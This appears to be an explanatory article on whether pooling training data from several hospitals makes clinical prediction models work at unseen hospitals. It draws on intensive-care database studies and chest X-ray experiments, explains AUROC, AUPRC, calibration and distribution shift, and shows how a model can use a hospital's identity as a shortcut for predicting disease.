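# Does more, and more varied, training data make clinical AI work at new hospitals?

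## How a clinical model is tested at a new hospital, and what extra data can change

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses a patient's hospital data, such as laboratory results or an X-ray image, to estimate the chance that the patient has a disease or will have an event such as death within 28 days. Developers train it on past cases with known outcomes. Hospitals differ in their patients, machines and practices, and a model that works well at its training hospital often does worse elsewhere. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, trace the problem to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on outside data. They argue that developers should expect such failures as the norm.

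The usual remedy is pooled training, in which developers combine the records of several hospitals and train one model on all of them. How much this helps is hard to establish because researchers test models in different ways and score them with different measures, and the same added data can improve one score while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

### Testing inside and outside the training hospitals

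In internal testing, developers evaluate a model on patients from the same source as its training patients. Often they split the records at random, train on 70% and test on the other 30%. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling the two parts independent, since both come from one dataset. They prefer resampling the data many times, which uses every record for training. With either method, an internal test can detect overfitting, which is a model's reliance on chance patterns in its training data. It cannot show how well the model would work with another hospital's scanners or laboratory, because the test data came from the same scanners and laboratory as the training data.

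To check whether a clinical model works at a new hospital, developers need to test it at an unseen hospital, one that contributed no training data. The medical literature calls this external validation. The result depends on which hospital they pick. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, a study of patients with bleeding around the brain, concluded that a single external validation can therefore give a false impression of a model.

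Leave-one-hospital-out testing uses each hospital in turn as the test site, so the results don't depend on a single hospital. In *An Electronic Medical Record–Based Prognostic Model for Inpatient Falls*, the developers fitted five models, each on the records of four hospitals, and tested each one on the remaining hospital. They then fitted the final model on the records of all five. The published scores therefore come from the five temporary models and serve as estimates of how the final model would perform at a sixth hospital.

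### What the scores measure

AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In a hypothetical ward of four patients, two have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model gives them risks of 0.8 and 0.3. It gives the two without sepsis 0.4 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a patient with sepsis and a patient without it, and the model ranks the patient with sepsis higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

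On this scale, a model sometimes loses little when it is used outside its training hospitals. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* reports an AUROC of 0.769 for a model tested on the patients it was trained on and 0.753 across four held-out hospitals. Collins and colleagues cite a model for predicting deterioration in covid-19 patients that scored between 0.75 and 0.77 in each of nine held-out regions of the United Kingdom. But hospitals within one city or country are probably more alike than hospitals on different continents, so these results are weak evidence of how well a model would work farther away.

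AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and recall is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. A common approximation is to rank patients by score and average the precision at each patient who has the condition. In the invented ward, those precisions are 1 out of 1 and 2 out of 3, which average 0.83. If the ward had twenty patients without sepsis instead of two, half of them scored 0.4 and half 0.1, the AUROC would still be 0.75. The AUPRC would drop to 0.58, because ten patients without sepsis would rank above the second patient with sepsis.

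So AUPRC can fall at a new hospital just because the disease is rarer there. Random guessing gets an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, as *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* points out, so in the ward its score falls from 0.50 to 0.09. Statisticians disagree about how much this dependence on prevalence matters. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) counts it against AUPRC, while *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) holds that it may be welcome or unwelcome depending on context. It is mostly a drawback when comparing hospitals.

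Neither measure captures calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about one in five should turn out to have the condition. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for ovarian tumours tested on 894 women outside its training data. Its AUROC was high, at 0.91, but 434 of the women had malignant tumours, 23% more than the model predicted. They also note that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but surgeons who followed the new figures would advise even women at extreme risk against advanced surgery.

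A hospital that has some outcomes of its own can easily correct poor calibration by refitting the model's risk scale to them. This corrects the size of the predicted risks but cannot improve how the model ranks patients. It is the mildest form of local adaptation, which also includes training the model further on local data. Calibration can also vary between hospitals when ranking does not. In *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction*, the AUROC was consistent across held-out hospitals while average calibration varied a good deal, though most of that variation came from one hospital with few patients.

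A model's average accuracy over all patients can hide poor accuracy in one group. Researchers can check for this with worst-group accuracy, which *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) defines as the lowest accuracy in any group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a model that detects an enlarged heart. Its accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded facts such as race, but was as low as 0.61 across groups that an algorithm found in the data. Differences in how common the condition was may explain part of the gap between 0.80 and 0.61, but the choice of groups clearly affects the result.

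### Why one hospital's data differ from another's

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) encountered several kinds of shift when they tested a mammography model from Duke University on images from Emory University and from iCAD, a software vendor. Women at Emory were younger on the whole than those at Duke, and women in the iCAD set were older. Disease prevalence also differed, with cancer present in 36 of 78 test images at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 cases from iCAD. About 80% of the Duke images came from GE machines, while all of the Emory images came from Hologic machines.

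The model's AUROC for malignancy fell from 0.84 at Duke to 0.74 at Emory, but with so few images the confidence intervals overlap and the size of the drop is uncertain. The effect is clearer at a fixed threshold. Moffett and colleagues set one that missed fewer than a fifth of the cancers at Duke. At that threshold, the model wrongly flagged 18 of 42 benign images at Duke and 65 of 76 at Emory.

A hospital's care practices also affect its records. Lasko and colleagues describe a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients did survive more often, because doctors were more likely to send them straight to intensive care. At a hospital that triaged them differently, the pattern could fail or reverse. Lasko and colleagues, however, say the main problem was that users wanted to know who could safely go home, while the model had learned to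 predict who survives with hospital care. A model may also identify a particular machine or hospital from the data and use it as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without reflecting the disease.

Label definitions are the last source. A sepsis model from Epic, a vendor of health record software, performed worse when outside researchers evaluated it, and Lasko and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to a more careful definition of sepsis in the new data. More records do not help much with this problem. According to *Causality matters in medical imaging*, hospitals may have to relabel some of their cases by hand before a model can work across them.

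### What more data can change

"More data helps" can mean three things. The first is that the model improves at the hospitals that supplied its training data, which an internal test is enough to show. The second is that it improves at a hospital that supplied none. The third is that a model works better at a target hospital, where it will be used, when it is trained on other hospitals' records together with the target's own than on the target's own alone. The model trained only on the target's records is a strong baseline, because those records already match the hospital's patients and machines. The third meaning also covers federated training, in which hospitals exchange model weights but not patient records.

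Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. Lasko and colleagues describe how developers often bring performance at a new site up to the original level by adding that site's data to training, then find that the model does little better than chance at a third site.

A learning curve helps to show why. Researchers often describe the error of a model trained on n patients as

error = floor + a·n^(−b)

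where a sets how much error the data can remove, b sets how fast the data remove it, and the floor is what remains however many patients of the same kind they add. At an unseen hospital, the floor includes a penalty for distribution shift. In the following invented example the removable error is 2/√n, the shift penalty is 0.05 and there is no other error.

| Training patients | Removable error | Shift penalty | Total at the unseen hospital |
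|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.05 | 0.113 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.05 | 0.070 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.056 |

At the training hospital, where there is no penalty, a hundredfold increase in data cuts the error to a tenth. At the unseen hospital, the same increase only halves the total error, and nearly nine tenths of what remains is the penalty. More data from the first hospital will never remove the penalty, but more varied data might lower it. If 10,000 patients drawn from several hospitals brought the penalty down to 0.025, the total error would be 0.045, which is lower than any number of patients from the first hospital could achieve. However, the formula doesn't imply that variety lowers the penalty, and adding data from a badly chosen hospital could raise it.

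Real curves are less regular. In *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*, Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on random samples of many sizes from 13 health datasets, each with roughly 250,000 to 4.7 million records. They asked how many records a model needs for an 80% chance of reaching 85% of the AUROC that the full dataset gives. One widely used method based on decision trees needed 100 records in a Canadian health survey, 670 in a set of covid-19 records and 1,410 in hospital discharges from Washington State.

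These numbers are small partly because the target, 85% of the AUROC reached with the full data, is low. If the full data give an AUROC of 0.80, 85% of that is 0.68, only three fifths of the way from guessing (0.50) to the full result. Mitsakakis and colleagues also built a calculator to predict the required number in advance. It did far better than older rules of thumb, but in the median case it was still off by a factor of about three. Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, likewise describe a point at which more records stop improving the results. Mitsakakis and colleagues always drew training and test patients from the same dataset, so their figures apply only to the training hospitals.

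Other tasks are still far from that point. In *A Multi-Center Dataset and Benchmark for SYNTAX Segmentation of Coronary Angiograms* (2026), Lau, Szyjut and colleagues trained models to outline and name the segments of the heart's arteries in X-ray images. Their dataset has 645 images from 106 patients at five centres. They trained on increasing shares of it, from 20% to 100%, and every model was still improving at 100%.

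Lau and colleagues also ran a leave-one-centre-out test, which shows how easily the effects of the amount of data and its source can be confused. Their leading model scored 0.539 on one held-out centre and 0.380 on another, on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the experts' outlines. The second centre had supplied more than half of the images, so holding it out left 279 for training, compared with 606 when the first was held out. Lau and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the unfamiliar centre or the smaller training set caused the lower score.

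The largest of these studies, *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026), used no patient data. It covered eight prediction tasks, including flight delays, weather and bank fraud, with 10,000 to about ten million training rows. Most of the test data came from a later period than the training data, so the shift was real. More data improved predictions on most tasks, but at very different rates. Rubachev and colleagues fitted a curve of the form above and found values of b from 0.0055 to 0.34. Ten times the data therefore removes about 1% of the removable error at the lowest b and 54% at the highest. The invented example, with b at 0.5, assumes a larger benefit from extra data than any of the eight tasks showed.

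On some tasks, adding data eventually made results worse, which the formula does not allow for. Developers tune a model by comparing versions of it on a validation set, which is data held back for that purpose. When Rubachev and colleagues tuned neural networks on data that resembled the training data, adding rows beyond about a million kept improving results on familiar data but worsened them on the shifted data. The effect was clearest for weather, flight delays and cooking times. Tuning on data closer to the test conditions generally prevented it. If the same holds in medicine, developers who pool records would do well to tune on a hospital outside the pool, but results from flights and weather are weak evidence that it does.

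Rubachev and colleagues also tested a situation close to that of a target hospital with some data of its own. They took a foundation model, which is trained once on broad data for reuse on many tasks, and gave it examples from the target conditions alongside the ordinary training rows. They tried this on three tasks and deliberately increased the difference between the training and target conditions. The matching examples helped a great deal when there were few training rows. As the researchers added more ordinary rows, which did not match the target conditions, the model's predictions for the target conditions began to get worse again.

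## Intensive care records from four databases in three countries

Intensive care is well suited to testing pooled training because units record vital signs and laboratory results around the clock, and a few hospitals have released these records for research. In *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning* (2024), Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues used four of these databases, covering 334,812 stays, to test whether training on several sources helps at a hospital not included in the training data. Their preprint, *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), describes the same experiments with slightly different figures and gives a score for every combination of training and test data.

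### Four databases and three ways to train

Three of the databases each come from a single hospital: AUMCdb from Amsterdam, HiRID from Switzerland and MIMIC-IV from the United States. The fourth, eICU, covers 208 American hospitals and holds more than half of the stays. In Amsterdam 72% of patients were surgical cases, while in eICU 79% were medical. Among patients still in intensive care after 30 hours, 15.8% in the Amsterdam data died before leaving the unit, compared with 5.5% in eICU.

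The researchers trained neural networks for three tasks. One network predicts, 24 hours into the stay, whether the patient will die in intensive care. The other two run every hour and predict whether acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) or sepsis will begin within the next six hours. All of them use the same 52 measurements, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values, but no information on medication or earlier illnesses.

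Software translated each database's codes into a shared set of clinical concepts, but some labels still differed between databases. Sepsis requires a suspected infection, which the researchers normally identified from antibiotics together with a laboratory culture. HiRID had no culture results and those in eICU were unreliable, so the researchers used antibiotics alone for these two databases.

Each network was trained in three ways. A single-source model learns from one database. A pooled model learns from every database except the one that supplies the test patients, so the test database stands in for an unseen hospital. An all-source model learns from all four, including other patients from the test database, like a target hospital that adds outside records to its own.

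### What pooling recovered

At their training hospitals, the models in the published paper had AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.869 for death, 0.823 to 0.866 for kidney injury and 0.749 to 0.824 for sepsis. At other hospitals, the AUROC dropped by as much as 0.200. The preprint's tables contain a few larger drops. For example, a kidney injury model trained in Amsterdam had an AUROC of 0.885 on Amsterdam patients and 0.645 on Swiss ones.

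Pooled models did roughly as well as the best single-source model. The table gives the preprint's AUROCs for one of the three network types the researchers tried.

| Outcome | Test database | Other sources singly, worst to best | Other three pooled | Test database alone | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | AUMCdb | 0.753–0.825 | 0.827 | 0.839 | 0.842 |
| Death | HiRID | 0.746–0.808 | 0.785 | 0.859 | 0.864 |
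| Death | eICU | 0.730–0.821 | 0.828 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Death | MIMIC-IV | 0.756–0.848 | 0.839 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Kidney injury | AUMCdb | 0.704–0.884 | 0.856 | 0.885 | 0.899 |
| Kidney injury | HiRID | 0.645–0.709 | 0.683 | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| Kidney injury | eICU | 0.640–0.842 | 0.804 | 0.875 | 0.863 |
| Kidney injury | MIMIC-IV | 0.641–0.848 | 0.835 | 0.876 | 0.873 |
| Sepsis | AUMCdb | 0.697–0.723 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.808 |
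| Sepsis | HiRID | 0.672–0.722 | 0.746 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.597–0.697 | 0.711 | 0.741 | 0.744 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 0.657–0.764 | 0.787 | 0.816 | 0.831 |

How the pooled model compared with the best single source depended on the outcome. Across all three types of network, the pooled model did better in 9 of 12 comparisons for sepsis and 7 of 12 for death, often by very little, but in only 1 of 12 for kidney injury.

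A developer with no data from the new hospital cannot tell which single source will work best there, so pooling is still useful as protection against a bad choice. In every row of the table, the pooled model beat the worst single source, by at least 0.038 and sometimes by more than 0.15. But it also did worse in every row than the model trained on the test database, by 0.143 for kidney injury in the Swiss data.

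Adding outside records to a hospital's own had mixed effects. The all-source model beat the model trained on the test database alone in seven rows, tied in one and lost in four. By far the largest gain, from 0.753 to 0.808, was for sepsis in Amsterdam. That database had only 764 sepsis cases, probably too few to train a good model on their own.

### Why a compatible hospital seems to matter more than volume

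The kidney injury results suggest that the number of records is not what matters most, because a model trained on pooled data did worse than one trained on a single source. A model trained on MIMIC-IV alone, which had 66,032 eligible stays, scored 0.842 on test patients in eICU. When the researchers added 52,062 stays from Amsterdam and Switzerland, the score fell to 0.804.

Models trained on either European database alone predicted kidney injury poorly in eICU, with AUROCs of 0.675 and 0.640. The weighting used when databases were combined probably added to the problem. In the preprint, each database counts equally in training whatever its size, so European records received two thirds of the weight but made up 44% of the stays. Weighting every patient equally might have reduced performance less.

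Rockenschaub and colleagues conclude that good performance at a new hospital still depended on having compatible hospitals in the training data. Their experiment supports this but doesn't prove it, because the two European databases were also the smallest, and a small database makes a poor training set for any hospital. Comparing how models trained on the two American databases performed in Europe gives better evidence. eICU had two and a half times as many eligible stays for kidney injury as MIMIC-IV, yet the model trained on it did slightly worse in Amsterdam (0.866 against 0.884) and no better in Switzerland (0.707 against 0.709).

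Schinkel, Bennis and colleagues (2023), in *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development*, held the amount of training data fixed, which separates the effect of variety from that of volume. Models trained on several patient cohorts could do significantly better in new settings than models trained on the same amount of data from one cohort. This fits the idea of compatibility, since a mix of hospitals is more likely to include one that resembles the new hospital. But developers might do better still by choosing training hospitals for their similarity to the new one.

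### The oracle comparison

A model's score at a new hospital depends partly on how hard it is to rank that hospital's patients by risk. In the preprint, a sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU patients and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV patients. Sepsis was easier to predict in MIMIC-IV, where a model trained on that database reached 0.824. The eICU model scored 0.055 lower than that, a loss that doesn't show up when only its own two scores are compared.

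Rockenschaub and colleagues call the model trained on the test database an oracle, because it uses data that a developer facing an unseen hospital would not have. They recommend reporting an oracle's score in any external test with enough patients to train one. The comparison can also show that a model transferred well. The kidney injury model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.876 on MIMIC-IV and 0.884 on the Amsterdam database, a slight rise much like the sepsis model's. Here the oracle scored 0.885, only 0.001 higher than the transferred model.

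An oracle, meaning a model trained on the test database's own data, is an upper limit only if that database is large. With another type of network, the kidney injury model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.907 in Amsterdam, while the model trained on Amsterdam's own 20,290 eligible stays scored 0.887. At a small hospital, the oracle could be so weak that a mediocre outside model looks good by comparison.

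### Overestimated risks and five special algorithms

Pooled models often overestimated risk, even when they ranked patients well. Rockenschaub and colleagues had recalibrated every model before checking this, but on patients from the training databases. Differences in outcome rates are a likely cause. When eICU was the test database, the death rates in the other three were 15.8%, 8.2% and 7.3%, on average about twice eICU's 5.5%. Risks that match the training databases will then be too high in eICU, unless the 52 measurements account for its lower death rate.

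Ordinary pooled training minimises the average error over the training databases. A pattern that holds in only one of them, such as a local habit of ordering certain tests when doctors suspect sepsis, can lower that average and then mislead at the next hospital. The researchers therefore also tried five algorithms that favour patterns common to all the training databases:

- CORAL penalises differences between databases in the network's internal representation of patients.
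- VREx penalises a network whose errors are larger on some databases than on others.
- Fishr does the same for gradients, the quantities that determine how training changes the network.
- MLDG repeatedly sets some of the training databases aside and prefers changes that also help on those.
- GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever database the network currently predicts worst.

None of the methods consistently beat ordinary pooled training. GroupDRO came closest. Across twelve combinations of outcome and test database, it was significantly better in two and never significantly worse. VREx produced the largest single gain, raising the AUROC for kidney injury in the Swiss data from 0.683 to 0.754, but it lowered the AUROC for the same outcome in eICU from 0.804 to 0.656. Fishr did worst on sepsis, where its AUROC in MIMIC-IV fell from 0.787 to 0.584, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

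Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that three training databases may be too few for an algorithm to learn which patterns are common to hospitals in general. But they also note that ordinary training seems to improve as hospitals are added, so the algorithms may never clearly outperform it. Tuning may also have played a part, because the researchers chose each model's settings using patients from the training databases. In experiments by Rubachev and colleagues on flights and weather, that practice led to worse results on shifted data. Nobody has shown that tuning on a separate hospital would have let these algorithms outperform ordinary training.

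### Forty-six American hospitals

When a model is trained on more hospitals, at least one of them is more likely to resemble a new hospital. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, used 50,106 stays from 46 eICU hospitals, each with at least 500 stays. They trained a logistic regression on half of the hospitals to predict death in hospital, then tested it on each of the others.

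The model had an AUROC of 0.854 in internal testing. At the unseen hospitals the average was a little lower, by an amount that Johnson and colleagues consider small in practice, but individual scores varied widely, from 0.688 to 0.933. Some of that variation must be chance, since a sample of several hundred patients includes few deaths. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths ranged from 0.56 to 1.43, so the model predicted far too many deaths at one hospital and far too few at another.

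Johnson and colleagues then tested whether a hospital would do better to train its own model than to use the multi-centre one. They took the largest test hospital, set aside 500 patients for testing and released the rest in batches of 200. After each batch, they trained a new local model and used the same patients to recalibrate the multi-centre model. Recalibration doesn't change how a model ranks patients, so the multi-centre model's AUROC stayed at 0.849. The local model's AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.796 after 2,400 patients. Two other hospitals showed a similar pattern.

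The local model was still improving when it had used all the available patients' data, so at a hospital with many more records it might outperform the pooled model. Johnson and colleagues expected the local model to do better once it had enough data, and they claim only that it had not yet done so with the data they had. They never trained a model on local and outside records together, though such a model would probably have been the strongest competitor.

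Pooling did much better here than with the four databases, possibly because of the choice of hospitals. All 46 are in the United States and took part in the same Philips telemedicine programme. Rockenschaub and colleagues mention two later studies of eICU in which models lost little performance when moved between its regions or hospitals. They suggest that in a database with so many hospitals, almost every test hospital resembles one of the training hospitals.

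Local training looks better when the outside data come from a single foreign hospital. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared MIMIC-IV with records from a university hospital in Dresden. Locally trained models generally performed better once a hospital had enough data of its own, and outside models were useful mainly when it had very little. Simple models lost less performance between the two hospitals than complex ones did. Simplicity may also have helped Johnson's logistic regression, although Johnson and colleagues report similar results with a more complex method.

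How well a model works at a new hospital also depends on the outcome it predicts. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. These models, trained on records from many institutions, had done very well on independent patients from the same database. They did much worse at one new hospital, where models trained by the same method on the hospital's own records did very well. The evaluators think the main reason is the outcome being predicted. Whether a child goes to intensive care depends on free beds, staffing and local rules as well as on illness, and records from other hospitals contain little information about those conditions at the new hospital.

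### From one hospital to thirty-two

Johnson and colleagues compared models trained on one large pool with models trained on one hospital. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction*, trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 hospitals and tested each model on the remaining hospitals. The models predicted death from heart and circulatory disease. The data come from lung screening rather than intensive care, and cover 53,452 heavy smokers in a trial at 33 American hospitals.

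Lai and colleagues used earlier medical studies to limit what their main model could learn from the data. For each risk factor, such as smoking or calcium in the heart's arteries, these studies set the strength of the effect, a permitted range or at least its direction. The researchers compared this model with a version without four of these limits, and with a model that had none.

They also measured the calibration slope, which is how steeply actual risk rises as predicted risk rises. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. The slope errors in the table are distances from 1 at the median hospital.

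| Hospitals pooled | AUROC, limited model | AUROC, four limits lifted | Slope error, limited model | Slope error, no limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.698 | 0.178 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.713 | 0.173 | 0.183 |
| 4 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.160 | 0.072 |
| 8 | 0.726 | 0.724 | 0.166 | 0.035 |
| 16 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.166 | 0.021 |
| 32 | 0.726 | 0.725 | 0.153 | 0.017 |

The limited model's AUROC hardly changed from 1 hospital to 32. With four limits lifted, more than nine tenths of the total gain in AUROC came by the fourth hospital. More flexible methods gained more from pooling because they started lower. A neural network's AUROC rose from 0.601 with one hospital to 0.727 with 32, and that of a method based on decision trees rose from 0.618 to 0.728. With 32 hospitals, the models' AUROCs were within about 0.005 of one another.

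Without limits, the model's calibration kept improving after its ranking had almost stopped improving. Its slope error halved between four hospitals and eight, and kept shrinking after that. The limited model's slope error stayed near 0.16, because most of its weights were fixed in advance and extra patients could not correct them. A developer with one hospital's data would therefore do better with the limits, and a developer with data from 32 would get better calibration without them.

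Lai and colleagues also asked how many of the 33 hospitals had enough patients to train a model alone, using a standard formula for the smallest sample that limits overfitting. The limited model needed 1,110 people, and 12 hospitals had that many. The model without limits needed 6,043, more than any hospital had. The training data averaged about 1,100 people per hospital, so reaching 6,043 would take five or six typical hospitals, roughly the number at which the AUROC stops rising. By the same formula, the neural network needed 42,300 people, more than the 37,521 in the entire training set.

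Published work helps explain the limited model's success with one hospital. It supplied 9 of the 13 weights in that version, so the model in effect pooled results, rather than records, from earlier studies of many thousands of patients elsewhere. One of the weights came from the same screening trial, but replacing it with a figure from another trial changed the AUROC by less than 0.001.

The flat curve also suggests that distribution shift was small in this trial. If the hospitals had differed much in how risk factors relate to death, a model trained at one should have lost accuracy at the other 32, and adding hospitals should have helped even with the limits in place. Single hospitals had too few deaths to learn from, about 54 each in the training data, and more patients of the same kind can fix that. The kidney injury models from Amsterdam and Switzerland had a different problem, which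 the extra stays did not solve.

### The limits of Western data

The hospitals in Johnson's and Lai's studies are all American, and the four intensive care databases come from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Rockenschaub and colleagues used all the major open intensive care databases then available, and say it is unclear whether their findings apply outside the United States and Europe. Only the two American databases recorded race, and about three quarters of the stays in them were by White patients. These experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about hospitals in countries where different diseases are common, or where there are fewer intensive care beds or laboratory tests.

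These results give some reason for caution. Kidney injury models lost up to about 0.2 in AUROC when moved between wealthy countries with broadly similar medicine, and pooling databases recovered much of that loss only when the pool included one that already transferred well. Adding another hundred American hospitals would make the training data more likely to include a good match for the next American hospital, but it may do little for a hospital that resembles none of them.

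## Chest X-rays pooled from pairs of hospitals

In intensive care, pooled training helped least when the added hospitals differed too much from the test hospital. Pooling X-rays can cause an additional problem because each image carries traces of the machine and software that produced it. A model can often use these traces to identify the hospital. If one hospital in the pool has much more disease than another, the model can then use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting disease.

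### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Much of the worry about this goes back to *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Software or curators had labelled 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled them also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility.

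The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. Indiana was the unseen hospital. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues compared each network's score on new patients from its own training hospitals with its score elsewhere. The score was significantly lower elsewhere in three of the five comparisons: training at NIH and testing at Mount Sinai, training at Mount Sinai and testing at NIH, and training on pooled data from both and testing at Indiana.

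The pooled network had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three quarters of the pairs in the combined test set, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. The combined score is higher because a network can rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

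The pooled network scored best of the three in Indiana, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 does not mean that pooling hurt performance there. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, however, and the differences may be due to chance. Pooling mainly affected the internal test score, which it greatly inflated. Within the two training hospitals it changed little, with the AUROC rising by 0.003 at Mount Sinai and falling by 0.017 at NIH.

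A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray helped, but they weren't necessary. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source. Another network perfectly separated Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients, whose portable X-rays came from a different manufacturer's machines. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41% against 33%), so a model trained at a single hospital can learn this kind of shortcut too.

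To isolate the effect of unequal disease rates, the researchers built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall pneumonia prevalence was always 5%, and only the split between hospitals varied. With 5% at each hospital, the network had an AUROC of 0.739 in internal testing and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUROC rose to 0.899, while the Indiana AUROC was 0.641. The reverse imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. This suggests the shortcut can also harm ranking at an unseen hospital, but Indiana had only 39 cases and its confidence intervals overlap.

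### Adding a second hospital

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested pooling on a larger scale, with four public datasets and nine labels: seven findings such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, one for the presence of any of the seven, and one for no finding. For each label, they trained one network on a single dataset and another on that dataset plus a second one. Each dataset could be supplemented with any of the other three, which gives 12 combinations and, across the nine labels, 108 comparisons. They trained every network three times with different random seeds.

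The researchers tested both networks in each comparison on patients from both hospitals. They divided these patients into four groups, those with and without the condition at each hospital, and recorded each network's worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it did worst. A network can score well only if it is accurate for all four groups.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though the pooled network had trained on images from both test hospitals and the other network on images from only one. How often accuracy fell depended on which dataset the researchers added.

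| Added dataset | Source | Frontal X-rays | Pneumonia prevalence | Comparisons made worse, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Boston | 243,000 | 6.82% | 9 |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 192,000 | 2.43% | 10 |
| PadChest | Spain | 100,000 | 4.84% | 12 |
| NIH | Maryland | 113,000 | 1.31% | 16 |

Pooling also increases the number of training images, which should help by itself. When Compton and colleagues cut each pooled set down to the size of the original dataset, the share of comparisons in which pooling made results worse rose to 51%. Some of the benefit of pooling therefore came from having more images.

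These percentages alone don't show that adding a hospital does harm, because random variation between training runs would lower the score about half the time even if the extra data made no difference. They also don't show how large the losses were. But they do support the weaker conclusion that a developer can't rely on a second hospital's data to help with that second hospital's patients, which goes against common practice. The results also varied by condition. Extra data nearly always helped with an enlarged heart, while for pneumonia there were few gains and many large losses.

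### How a hospital becomes a clue to disease

Combining MIMIC and NIH shows how the shortcut arises. MIMIC has about 16,600 pneumonia images among its 243,000, and NIH has about 1,500 among its 113,000. MIMIC therefore supplies 68% of the pooled images but 92% of the pneumonia cases. A network that recognises the hospital can put the chance of pneumonia at 6.8% for a MIMIC image and 1.3% for an NIH image without using any information from the lungs. Training favours this shortcut because it reduces the network's error on the training data.

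Now take two patients, one at each hospital, with the same shadow on the lung. Suppose the shadow is 20 times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it, and that the network reports pneumonia when its estimated risk is above 50%. Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of disease before the X-ray by 20, gives these risks:

| Network | Starting risk used | MIMIC patient | NIH patient |
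|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on MIMIC alone | 6.8% for both | 59% | 59% |
| Pooled, ignores the hospital | 5.1% for both | 52% | 52% |
| Pooled, recognises the hospital | 6.8% and 1.3% | 59% | 21% |

The network trained on MIMIC alone detects both cases of pneumonia. After training on NIH images as well, it can miss the one at NIH, because it has learned that pneumonia is rare there. In that case, adding a hospital's data makes the model worse for the sick patients at that hospital.

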